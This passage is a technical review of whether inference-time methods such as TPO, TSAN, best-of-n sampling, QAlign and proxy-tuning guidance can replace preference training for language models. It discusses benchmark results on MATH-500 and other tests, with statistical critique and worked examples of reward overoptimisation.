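Mo and colleagues claim in their abstract that after three rounds of TSAN, the SFT model outperforms both Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the best earlier inference-time method, by which they mean TPO. Their MATH-500 results support only the claim about Instruct. They ran 4-bit versions of the Llama models, which save memory by storing each weight in about four bits instead of the usual sixteen, but they did not label Mistral-Small as 4-bit.

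| Model | One answer (%) | Three rounds of TPO (%) | Three rounds of TSAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B SFT, 4-bit | 22.0 | 32.0 | 28.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT after DPO, 4-bit | 25.8 | not given | not given |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 4-bit | 24.0 | not given | 38.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 27.6 | not given | 32.2 |

TSAN raised the SFT model's score by 6.2 points, or 2.3 standard errors, which is probably a real gain. That put the model 4.2 points ahead of Instruct and 2.4 ahead of the DPO model, but these leads are only 1.5 and 0.9 standard errors and could be noise. TSAN scored 3.8 points below TPO, the older method, and that gap could also be noise. TPO beat Instruct by 8 points, or 2.8 standard errors, which is the clearest lead over Instruct in either paper.

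The claim is only partly true on the other tests. After three rounds of TSAN, the SFT model still trailed Instruct on both AlpacaEval 2 measures and in average reward on conversational prompts. It beat Instruct on two safety tests and on Arena-Hard 2, a set of difficult requests. It also beat TPO on five of seven measures, though some margins were tiny.

Going from three rounds to five left every MATH-500 score in the table unchanged under both methods, although the answers did change. Mo and colleagues report that Instruct's average reward on MATH-500 rose from −8.34 to −3.35 over three rounds of TSAN, then to −3.03 after five, but the last two rounds left the number of correct answers at 190. Those rounds either improved only the presentation of the solutions or fixed exactly as many as they spoiled. Larger settings for TSAN also raised the reward on MATH-500, but the paper gives no accuracy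 for them.

TSAN helped the tuned model more than the SFT model. With TSAN applied to both, Instruct gained 14 points and its lead grew from 2 points to 9.8, a gap of more than three standard errors. TPO, by contrast, brought the two models level when applied to both. If the TSAN result is reliable, a user who has both models and is willing to run three rounds should start from the tuned one.

### Why do the same models score so differently?

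The one-answer scores in the two papers are 30 to 42 points apart.

| Model | TPO paper (%) | TSAN paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 61.8 | 22.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT after DPO | 63.4 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 57.6 | 27.6 |

The higher scores are much more plausible. Instruct scored 56.4% on the full MATH test in an independent evaluation by Lambert and colleagues. Even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model with about a ninth as many parameters, scores above 24%. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.6% for it on MATH-500.

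The 4-bit weights can explain at most part of the drop. Such compression usually reduces a large model's accuracy only slightly, and Mistral-Small lost 30 points even though it wasn't labeled as a 4-bit version.

The models probably gave worse answers in the TSAN paper. A strict or faulty grading program could have marked correct solutions as wrong, for example by requiring the final result in a particular format, but the models also did worse on tests that have no final result. Mistral-Small's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.7% in the TPO paper and 15.8% in the TSAN paper. Its average reward on conversational prompts was −0.4 in the first and −3.1 in the second, although both groups used FsfairX to score the answers. Each group drew its own sample of 500 prompts, but that should make little difference to the average.

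A low limit on answer length would have this effect because it would cut solutions off before the end. So would a prompt without the special formatting that a chat model was trained with. Both groups used step-by-step prompts without examples and the same settings for sampling randomness. The appendix to Mo and colleagues' paper lists these settings but not a length limit or a grading method. Their result for gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes long reasoning before it answers, is some evidence against a length limit. The model scored 96.0%, but a short limit should have hurt it the most, unless they ran it with different settings. They have published their code, so another group could look for the cause by rerunning Mistral-Small, the smallest of the affected models.

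For now, TSAN's result is weak evidence that three rounds of feedback can replace preference training. Instruct with TSAN scored 38.0%, 28 points below what Li and colleagues obtained from the same model with one answer and no feedback. If a fault in the set-up spoiled many of the first answers, part of the gain from extra rounds may be recovery from that fault, because sampling more answers and keeping the best would favour those the fault had not spoiled.

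The TSAN paper partly replicates TPO. Mo and colleagues, who had no stake in TPO's success, found a gain of 10 points for the SFT model, close to Li and colleagues' 8.2 and 9.4. But a gain that starts from 22% may well have different causes from one that starts from 62%.

### Is it the feedback or the extra samples?

Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-n sampling only on general prompts. In their poster, TPO won 59.3% of comparisons against the best of 60 samples on AlpacaEval 2, 53.5% on Arena-Hard and 59.7% on conversational prompts. If each figure comes from 100 prompts, its standard error is about 5 points, so the Arena-Hard result is within one standard error of 50%. The average of 57.5% would be about two and a half of its own standard errors above 50%. This is moderate evidence that feedback helps with general requests, but little evidence about whether it helps with mathematics.

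Wang, Cai and colleagues made the missing comparison while testing their own method, which uses the reward model's gradients to adjust tokens during generation. They ran TPO with two rounds and batches of two on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model from Alibaba. This setup produces six answers with ten model calls per question, and uses close to the same compute as eight ordinary samples. A "greedy" answer takes the most likely token at every step. AMC is an American competition that is easier than AIME.

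| Method | Answers | MATH-500 (%) | AMC (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 1 | 71.2 | 43.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| TPO | 6 | 77.6 | 55.9 | 6.7 | 11.1 |

On MATH-500 and AMC, TPO did about as well as best-of-8. On the 60 AIME problems from both years, it scored about 15 points lower than a majority vote, a gap of a little more than two standard errors.

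The main cause of the AIME result is more likely to be the revisions than the reward model, since best-of-8 picked out many more correct answers than TPO did. Two starting samples will rarely include a correct answer to an AIME question, and four rewrites of a wrong answer may well repeat its basic mistake. Eight separate attempts give more chances to find a different approach.

Wang and colleagues tested TPO under unfavorable conditions. Their batches were smaller than those Li and colleagues used, and their model was a tenth the size. Li and colleagues had already found that TPO could make a small model worse. Wang and colleagues also had a competing method to promote. Even so, theirs is the closest available test of feedback against plain sampling in mathematics, and the feedback showed no advantage.

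Selection alone can produce gains as large as TPO's. In the same experiments, best-of-8 beat the greedy answer on MATH-500 by 6.6 points for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and by 11.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TPO's gains of 8.2 and 9.4 points for the 70B SFT model fall between those figures, and TPO chose from 15 answers rather than 8. Selection could account for TPO's whole improvement, but confirming this would require a direct test on the 70B model.

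Sampling without any feedback can nearly match a tuned model. Wang and colleagues found that a majority vote over eight answers raised the untuned Qwen-2.5-7B from 43.8% to 69.8% on MATH-500. After reinforcement learning, the same model scored 70.8% with one answer.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, isolated the effect of criticism in another way. Their method has no reward model. The language model writes eight solutions, then takes each of them through four rounds. In every round it rewrites the solution, criticises the rewrite and corrects it using the criticism. A majority vote over the eight final versions decides the answer. For comparison, they ran the same procedure without the criticism, so the model corrected its rewrite with no comments to work from. The MATH-500 results were:

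| Model | Greedy answer (%) | Majority vote, 8 answers (%) | Four rounds, no criticism (%) | Four rounds with criticism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |

The smaller model gained almost 29 points over a majority vote, and 26 of those came without criticism. Criticism added 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one. Both differences could be noise, though both are positive, as are most of the differences on the other four tests. A model that nearly doubles its score by rewriting its own work probably failed at first for simple reasons, such as leaving solutions unfinished or giving the result in the wrong format.

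The full procedure also takes 104 model calls per question, compared with 8 for the majority vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of starting samples, not the total computation. For the 7B model, the full procedure beats the majority vote by 2.6 points, and using a reward model to choose among the eight original samples recovered 2 of those points.

### Stronger and weaker models

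Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and feedback may not help newer models that reason better. Mo and colleagues found that five rounds of TPO lowered gpt-oss 20B's score on MATH-500 from 96.0% to 95.0%, while five rounds of TSAN raised it to 97.6%. TPO's net loss of five problems is well within the noise. TSAN's net gain of eight would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if TSAN spoiled no more than about four of the 480 answers that were already correct, and they don't report how many it spoiled.

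The two versions of the paper label one gpt-oss 120B result differently. The extended version lists a score of 96.4% for the model alone and the same score after five rounds of TSAN. The conference version labels the first of these rows "TSAN (T3)", meaning three rounds, and so gives no score for the model alone. The extended version's label is probably right, because the text of both versions compares gpt-oss 20B plus TSAN with plain gpt-oss 120B. If so, five rounds of TSAN did not improve the larger model's accuracy in mathematics.

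Mo and colleagues also tried Qwen-3-Plus, an Alibaba model available only through an online service. Its MATH-500 score rose from 90.0% to 90.6% after three rounds and 90.8% after five, a gain of four problems. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%, which suggests that the extra rounds mostly made its answers longer.

These models already score so high on MATH-500 that even a useful method could hardly show a clear gain. Harder tests such as AIME or GPQA would be more informative, but neither group ran TPO or TSAN on them.

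Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the other end of the scale, lost reward under TPO and gained it under TSAN. Neither paper reports its accuracy in mathematics. Bilal and colleagues' method, which relies on the model's own criticism, raised an 8B Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 56.2%, from 49.8% with a majority vote. The gain is about two standard errors, so a model of this size may be able to benefit from feedback on moderately hard problems. But the model solved four of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with this method, one fewer than with a single greedy answer.

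### Accuracy after each round

If feedback works like an optimisation procedure, accuracy should rise with each round and then level off. Bilal and colleagues tested this on the 2023 AMC problems by varying the number of starting answers and the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5 starting answers (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8 starting answers (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10 starting answers (%) | Ministral-8B, 5 starting answers (%) | Ministral-8B, 8 starting answers (%) | Ministral-8B, 10 starting answers (%) |
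|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 37.5 |

The test has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points and a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 8 points. Most of the differences in the table are therefore too small to be meaningful on their own. The weaker model may have improved up to the fourth round when it started from few answers. Ministral-8B had its best result after two rounds. A fifth round did not help in any of these six settings. With only three starting answers, the scores were erratic, and Ministral-8B went from 25.0% to 32.5%, down to 22.5%, then up to 37.5%.

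Individual corrections were unreliable in these experiments, and some turned right answers into wrong ones. The majority vote reduced the effect of these errors, because one bad correction among eight solutions seldom changes the result. TPO and TSAN keep earlier answers, which offers similar protection.

These experiments give no reason to run more than about four rounds on mathematics problems, and they show no measured benefit beyond two or three for the 70B models. The reward can keep rising after that, so it is a poor guide to when to stop. Accuracy after each round would be a better guide, measured on a few hundred problems with known answers and compared with the same number of plain samples. Li and colleagues could have measured this from the answers that TPO had already stored.

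One response to weak self-criticism is to train the model to criticize itself better. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict the feedback an outside source would give on its answers. At inference, the model writes that feedback itself and revises over several rounds, with no separate judge. The training might make each round more useful, but it also changes the weights, so results from such a model can't show whether rounds of feedback can replace tuning.

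## Can sampling with a reward model replace preference training?

Selecting the best of several samples may account for most of TPO's gain in mathematics, so selection alone might replace preference training. In the best-controlled comparison so far, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model did about as well in mathematics as the same model after DPO when both had 1,024 samples per question. To do this, the SFT model needed QAlign, a method that samples in an unusual way and then takes a vote. Returning the highest-scoring of 1,024 ordinary samples did far worse.

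### Three ways to choose from the same answers

Suppose a model answers the earlier coat question six times. The price rose by 20%, then fell by 20% to £48, and the question asks for the original price. Three answers cancel the two changes and give £48, two correctly give £50, and one applies both changes to the current price and gives £46.08. The rewards below are invented.

| Result | Number of answers | Reward of each | Weight of each, exp(r) | Total weight |
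|---|---|---|---|---|
| £48 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| £50 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 5.4 |
| £46.08 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 4.5 |

A majority vote does not use the rewards and returns £48. Best-of-n returns £46.08, the result of the answer with the highest reward. A reward-weighted vote gives each answer a weight of exp(r/β), adds up the weights for each result and returns the result with the largest total. With β = 1, as in the table, it returns £50.

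I chose these rewards so that the weighted vote would win, but it doesn't always. With β = 4 the weights are nearly equal and £48 wins, as in a majority vote. With β = 0.5 the single £46.08 answer outweighs the two £50 answers by 20.1 to 14.8, as in best-of-n. A majority vote works well when the model's mistakes are spread over many results, because the correct result can then win with a modest share. Best-of-n can find a correct answer that appears only once, but only if the reward model scores it highest.

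A vote that weights the original model's samples by exp(r/β) estimates the result of a vote among samples from the reward-tilted distribution, because the tilt multiplies each answer's probability by the same factor. This method is called importance sampling. Faria and Smith note that it works poorly when the original model rarely writes high-reward answers, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, then 1,024 weighted samples are equivalent to only about 1,024 × exp(−4) ≈ 19 samples from the tilted distribution.

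### Why more samples can make best-of-n worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the term "overoptimisation" and measured the effect. Human judgements are too expensive to collect for every answer, so they used one reward model as the "gold standard" and trained other reward models on its preferences. When they optimised against the trained models, the gold-standard score rose at first and later fell. For the same KL divergence from the original model, best-of-n tended to improve faster than reinforcement learning, and also to overoptimise faster.

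*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring answer's score is probably too high. If quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, half of the apparent gain from selection is error.

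Error of this kind reduces the gain, but true quality still rises with n. Quality falls only if the reward model is misleading near the top of its range. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct and get a reward of 2, one in a thousand contains a persuasive mistake and gets a reward of 3, and the rest contain ordinary mistakes and get a reward of 0. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the samples include at least one correct answer and no persuasive mistake.

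| Number of samples | Best-of-n accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 93 |
| 16 | 98 |
| 128 | 88 |
| 1,024 | 36 |
| 8,192 | 0.03 |

The reward-tilted distribution for the same question doesn't depend on the number of samples. With β = 0.5, correct answers have 96.8% of the probability and the persuasive mistake has 1.4%. Taking more samples only makes the estimates of these shares more accurate, and a vote among the samples would almost certainly return the correct result. But too strong a tilt favours the mistake, as in the earlier three-answer example. With β = 0.1, the mistake has 98% of the probability.

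If no two answers have the same score, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,024. Faria and Smith estimate the value of β at which the tilted distribution would have about the same typical reward as best-of-n. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives β ≈ 0.62 for 16 samples and 0.32 for 1,024. Raising n therefore amounts to reducing the penalty for departing from the original model. The match is only rough, since the rewards of best-of-n answers become less spread out as n grows, while those of the tilted distribution do not.

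Changing the weights doesn't avoid overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that a curve developed for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. The curve is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. As d increases, the curve rises to a peak and then falls.

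### How many samples are safe?

The answer depends partly on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

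where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of preference comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The term in M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about any others. On average, the best of m normally distributed rewards is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The benefit of extra data therefore grows very slowly. If p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises this bound by only about 11%.

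Since K is roughly log n − 1 for best-of-n, the formula suggests that n should grow at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. It doesn't give a usable value of n, because nobody can measure p for a real model. The general pattern held in tests that used up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues report that their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, for both best-of-n and tilting. However, they measured the larger model's reward, not whether answers were correct.

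Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a bound that applies more directly to mathematics. Let C be one divided by the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and let ε be the reward model's typical error on that model's answers. When answers are simply right or wrong, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is at most about

exp(−n/C) + ε√n,

up to a constant factor. The first term is the risk that the samples don't include a correct answer, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The second is the risk of choosing a wrong answer because of an error in its score, and it keeps growing. The best n is around C · log(1/ε), so for a question that the model solves one time in ten and a reward error of 0.1, it is a few dozen.

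Best-of-n can provably fall short of the best possible method in general, even with an ideal n. In right-or-wrong tasks, though, it is nearly optimal if n is chosen well. Choosing n is difficult because C and ε are unknown and differ from question to question.

Huang, Block and colleagues also propose a more cautious method called inference-time pessimism. It weights each answer in proportion to max(0, r − λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is a cut-off that the program calculates from the samples. The program then goes through fresh samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Because weight grows only linearly with reward above the cut-off, a rare answer with a mistakenly high reward can't gain an exponentially large weight, as it can under the usual tilt. They compared this method with the best of 8,192 samples in tests with the small model Phi-3-Mini.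 The figures are the percentage increase in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The reward model mattered far more than the method. With the weakest reward model, drawing 8,192 samples made the language model worse at school arithmetic. With Llama-RM, best-of-n did as well as pessimism on both tests, even though the comparison favoured pessimism. Huang, Block and colleagues used the best setting they found for pessimism, their own method, but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples, when fewer might have worked better.

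Khalaf and colleagues look directly for the best number of samples, n. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the curve of true reward against n has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call overoptimisation "inevitable", but their theorem allows a curve that never falls.

Their procedure, HedgeTune, estimates the peak from a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a trusted score. It can also tune two gentler versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, favouring those with higher rewards. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random before taking the best one, which closely approximates an exponential tilt on the answers' reward ranks. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward misleading for the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples,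 tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

The experiments tested 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models on summaries and general instructions, not reasoning. In mathematics, problems with known answers could provide the trusted scores.

### QAlign

Faria and Smith released QAlign in April 2025. It samples from the reward-tilted distribution by repeatedly rewriting part of a single answer.

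1. The model writes a complete answer.
2. The program picks a random point in the answer, with every token equally likely.
3. The model keeps the text before that point and writes a new ending.
4. The reward model scores the new answer.
5. The program accepts the new answer with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × old length / new length). If it rejects the new answer, it keeps the old one and counts it again.
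6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, and the program returns the most common final result in the whole chain of answers.

Suppose β is 0.5, the reward falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the answer grows from 200 tokens to 250. The reward factor is exp(−0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.55 and the length factor is 200/250 = 0.8, so the program accepts the new answer with probability 0.44. It would always accept the reverse change, since 1.82 × 1.25 is more than 1. The program sometimes accepts a lower reward, so the chain doesn't simply climb to the highest-scoring answer.

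The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a constant. Once the answers follow the tilted distribution, the rule makes the chain move from any answer A to any answer B as often as from B to A, so the distribution stays the same from step to step.

To see why the rule has this effect, take two answers with the same opening, and let s(A) and s(B) be the model's probabilities of writing their endings. The tilted probability of A is proportional to s(A) · exp(r_A/β). The chance of cutting A at the right point and writing B's ending is s(B)/length(A). Multiplying the two gives the rate of proposed moves from A to B:

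s(A) · s(B) · exp(r_A/β) / length(A).

The rate from B to A is the same, but with r_B and length(B) in place of r_A and length(A). Both rates contain s(A) · s(B), so the model's probabilities cancel when we divide the rate from B to A by the rate from A to B. This leaves exp((r_B − r_A)/β) × length(A)/length(B), the quantity in step 5. QAlign therefore doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. It could run on a proprietary model through an online service if the service lets users supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

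The guarantee applies only as the number of steps grows without limit, and the chain may approach its target slowly. If an answer goes wrong a tenth of the way through, only about one in ten steps cuts it early enough to remove the mistake. The steps also have to run one after another, while independent samples can run in parallel. But each step rewrites only half of the answer on average, so it generates about half as many new tokens as an independent sample.

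### QAlign against DPO

To compare QAlign with preference training, Faria and Smith ran QAlign on Tülu 3 8B SFT and took a majority vote among answers from the DPO model that Lambert and colleagues had trained from the same checkpoint. QAlign's reward model was trained on the same preference data as the DPO model. Each method used 1,024 answers per question. Faria and Smith set β to 0.5 for every test because this value led QAlign to accept about half of its rewrites on 128 GSM8K training problems.

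| Model and method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| SFT, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| SFT, reward-weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| SFT, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

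TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux tests academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. IFEval responses have no final answer to count, so the vote picks the response whose wording is most like the others'.

QAlign and DPO score about the same in mathematics. QAlign solves 11 more problems on MATH-500, a difference of 0.7 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, and DPO solves about one more of the 1,319 problems on GSM8K. QAlign's higher average across the five tests comes mostly from TruthfulQA. Without that test, QAlign averages 70.9 and DPO averages 70.7. The DPO model scores higher on three of the five tests, though by less than a point on each.

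The comparison is about as fair as any in this literature, because both methods use the same starting model, preference data and number of answers. They probably use similar amounts of compute too, since QAlign generates fewer tokens but needs an 8-billion-parameter reward model to process them.

The best-of-n result shows how much overoptimisation can hurt accuracy. Best-of-n scored 31.6% on MATH-500, 17.8 points below a majority vote over the same model's answers without a reward model. Lambert and colleagues measured 31.5% for this SFT model on MATH with one answer. The test settings differ, but using 1,024 samples seems to have gained little or nothing. The same rewards helped QAlign, which scored 8.6 points more than the majority vote, or 2.7 standard errors. So the reward model contained useful information about mathematics, but best-of-n wasted it by selecting the answers with the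 most extreme scores.

Voting itself also accounts for much of QAlign's success. The DPO model scored 42.0% on MATH with a single answer in Lambert and colleagues' tests, less than the 49.4% that the SFT model reached with a plain majority vote. QAlign leads the DPO model's single-answer score by about 16 points, but nearly all of that lead disappears when the DPO model also uses voting.

The result depends on drawing many samples. Averaged over the five tests, the DPO model made fewer errors than QAlign when both had few samples. As the number of samples grew, the DPO model's vote stopped improving earlier, and QAlign caught up. The tuned model is therefore still the better choice for a user who can draw only a few samples. QAlign also still requires collecting preferences, because the reward model needed the same data as DPO. It removes only the step of training the language model on them.

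Faria and Smith also tested QAlign on unfamiliar problems. They trained a reward model for mathematics on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and ran each method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, QAlign kept improving, while best-of-n led for a time and then got worse. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant details, best-of-n and the weighted vote lost more accuracy than the majority vote. QAlign eventually matched the majority vote there, so it avoided being harmed by the reward model's mistakes but ended up no more accurate than a method that doesn't use a reward model.

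### Comparisons outside reasoning

Two studies from 2026 compared sampling with tuned models on other tasks and reached different conclusions. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. Unlike a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, a preference model can represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

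Best-of-Nash samples 64 answers and compares every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer in the sample would be preferred to the pick more than half the time. In a test on summarising online posts, this raised an 8-billion-parameter SFT model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, about level with a DPO version of the model. The test used 100 prompts and a language model as judge, so each win rate could easily be off by several points.

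*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports less favourable results for sampling. To get answers that were both helpful and harmless, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues ran best-of-n on a score equal to helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness. They set λ using a small sample of prompts to keep average harmfulness within a limit. When other reward models judged the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, best-of-n was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO designed for safety, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the tuned models led overall and best-of-n was only comparable to SafeDPO.

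Chittepu and colleagues trust the reward models more than GPT, because GPT's ratings barely separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Its scores for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. But best-of-n selects answers for a high reward, and the reward models used for selection and for judging may well make some of the same mistakes. GPT is a different kind of judge and less likely to share them, so its result is harder to dismiss. Safe-RLHF came out ahead under both GPT and the reward models.

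## Can guidance during writing make an untuned model reason better?

Best-of-n sampling, QAlign and written feedback all work on complete answers. Guidance during writing changes which token or reasoning step comes next. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used it to raise an untuned 32-billion-parameter model from 68.6% to 80.7% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning on the same model gave 81.3%. But the guidance came from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning and scored 78.2% alone. Methods like this still require training, though on a smaller model.

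### How guidance changes one token

At each point in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit. The program computes exp(z) for each token and divides by the total to get probabilities. Guidance adds a term to the scores before this step, without changing the large model's weights.

The term can come from a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned:

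z_guided = z_large + α · (z_tuned − z_untuned).

The number α sets the strength of the guidance. If tuning made a token more likely in the small model, the formula makes it more likely in the large one too. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) named this method proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*.

Suppose an untuned large model is answering the earlier coat question about a 20% rise and a 20% cut. It has written "The two changes" and has three candidates for the next word. The scores are invented, and α is 1.

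| Next word | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Guided score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancel | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| multiply | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| are | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Without guidance, the model would probably write that the changes cancel and go on to the wrong answer, £48. With guidance, it would probably multiply 1.2 by 0.8. At α = 0.5 the choice is much closer, with 0.48 for "multiply" and 0.38 for "cancel". The small models are less capable than the large one, but many of their mistakes appear in both the tuned and untuned scores. Subtracting the untuned small model's scores removes these shared mistakes and leaves mainly the effect of tuning.

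*GenARM* (2024) uses a single small model instead of a pair. An ordinary reward model scores only complete answers, so it can't indicate which token should come next. As *PARM* (2025) explains, GenARM's reward model is a language model, and an answer's reward is the sum of the log probabilities this model assigns to its tokens. Training on preference pairs raises this sum for the better answer. During writing, the program multiplies the small model's log probability for each possible next token by a fixed weight and adds the result to the large model's score for that token.

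Both methods resemble the reward-tilted distribution, but they tilt one token at a time. To match the tilt over whole answers, each token's term would also have to reflect how good the possible continuations are. A token can look reasonable but have no good continuations, which is a bigger problem for a proof than for a polite reply.

### Chat improves more than arithmetic

Liu and colleagues guided the untuned Llama 2 70B with the tuned and untuned 7B versions. This closed 88% of the gap to Meta's tuned 70B model, averaged over five measures. The results differed greatly between following open-ended instructions, tested with AlpacaFarm, and solving problems.

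| Test | Untuned 70B | Tuned 7B alone | Guided 70B | Tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate (%) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, chat-tuned guide (%) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K, guide tuned on GSM8K (%) | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

Guidance closed 97% of the gap on AlpacaFarm but only 53% on GSM8K. A guide trained on GSM8K itself closed 76%. These models date from 2023, and current ones score far higher, but it is still useful to compare the guided model with its guide, the small tuned model, because there is no reason to run the large model if the guide does as well alone. In one of Liu and colleagues' programming tests, the 7B guide alone solved 53.6% of problems, while the guided 70B model solved 50.6%.

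The guidance affected reasoning as well as style. In the equations that a guided 13B model wrote for GSM8K, the guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 to the left of the equals sign, where the model has to choose what to calculate, and by 0.06 to the right, where only one value is correct.

### Guidance against reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same formula to reinforcement learning. They subtracted the scores of untuned Qwen2.5 models from the scores of versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They then added the difference to the scores of the untuned 32B model, with α = 1.

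| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AMC (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 32B | 68.6 | 52.5 | 3.3 |
| RL-tuned 7B alone | 76.3 | 55.9 | 15.6 |
| Untuned 32B, guided by the 7B pair | 79.0 | 58.4 | 16.4 |
| RL-tuned 14B alone | 78.2 | 58.7 | 14.4 |
| Untuned 32B, guided by the 14B pair | 80.7 | 65.2 | 18.3 |
| RL-tuned 32B | 81.3 | 69.6 | 27.6 |

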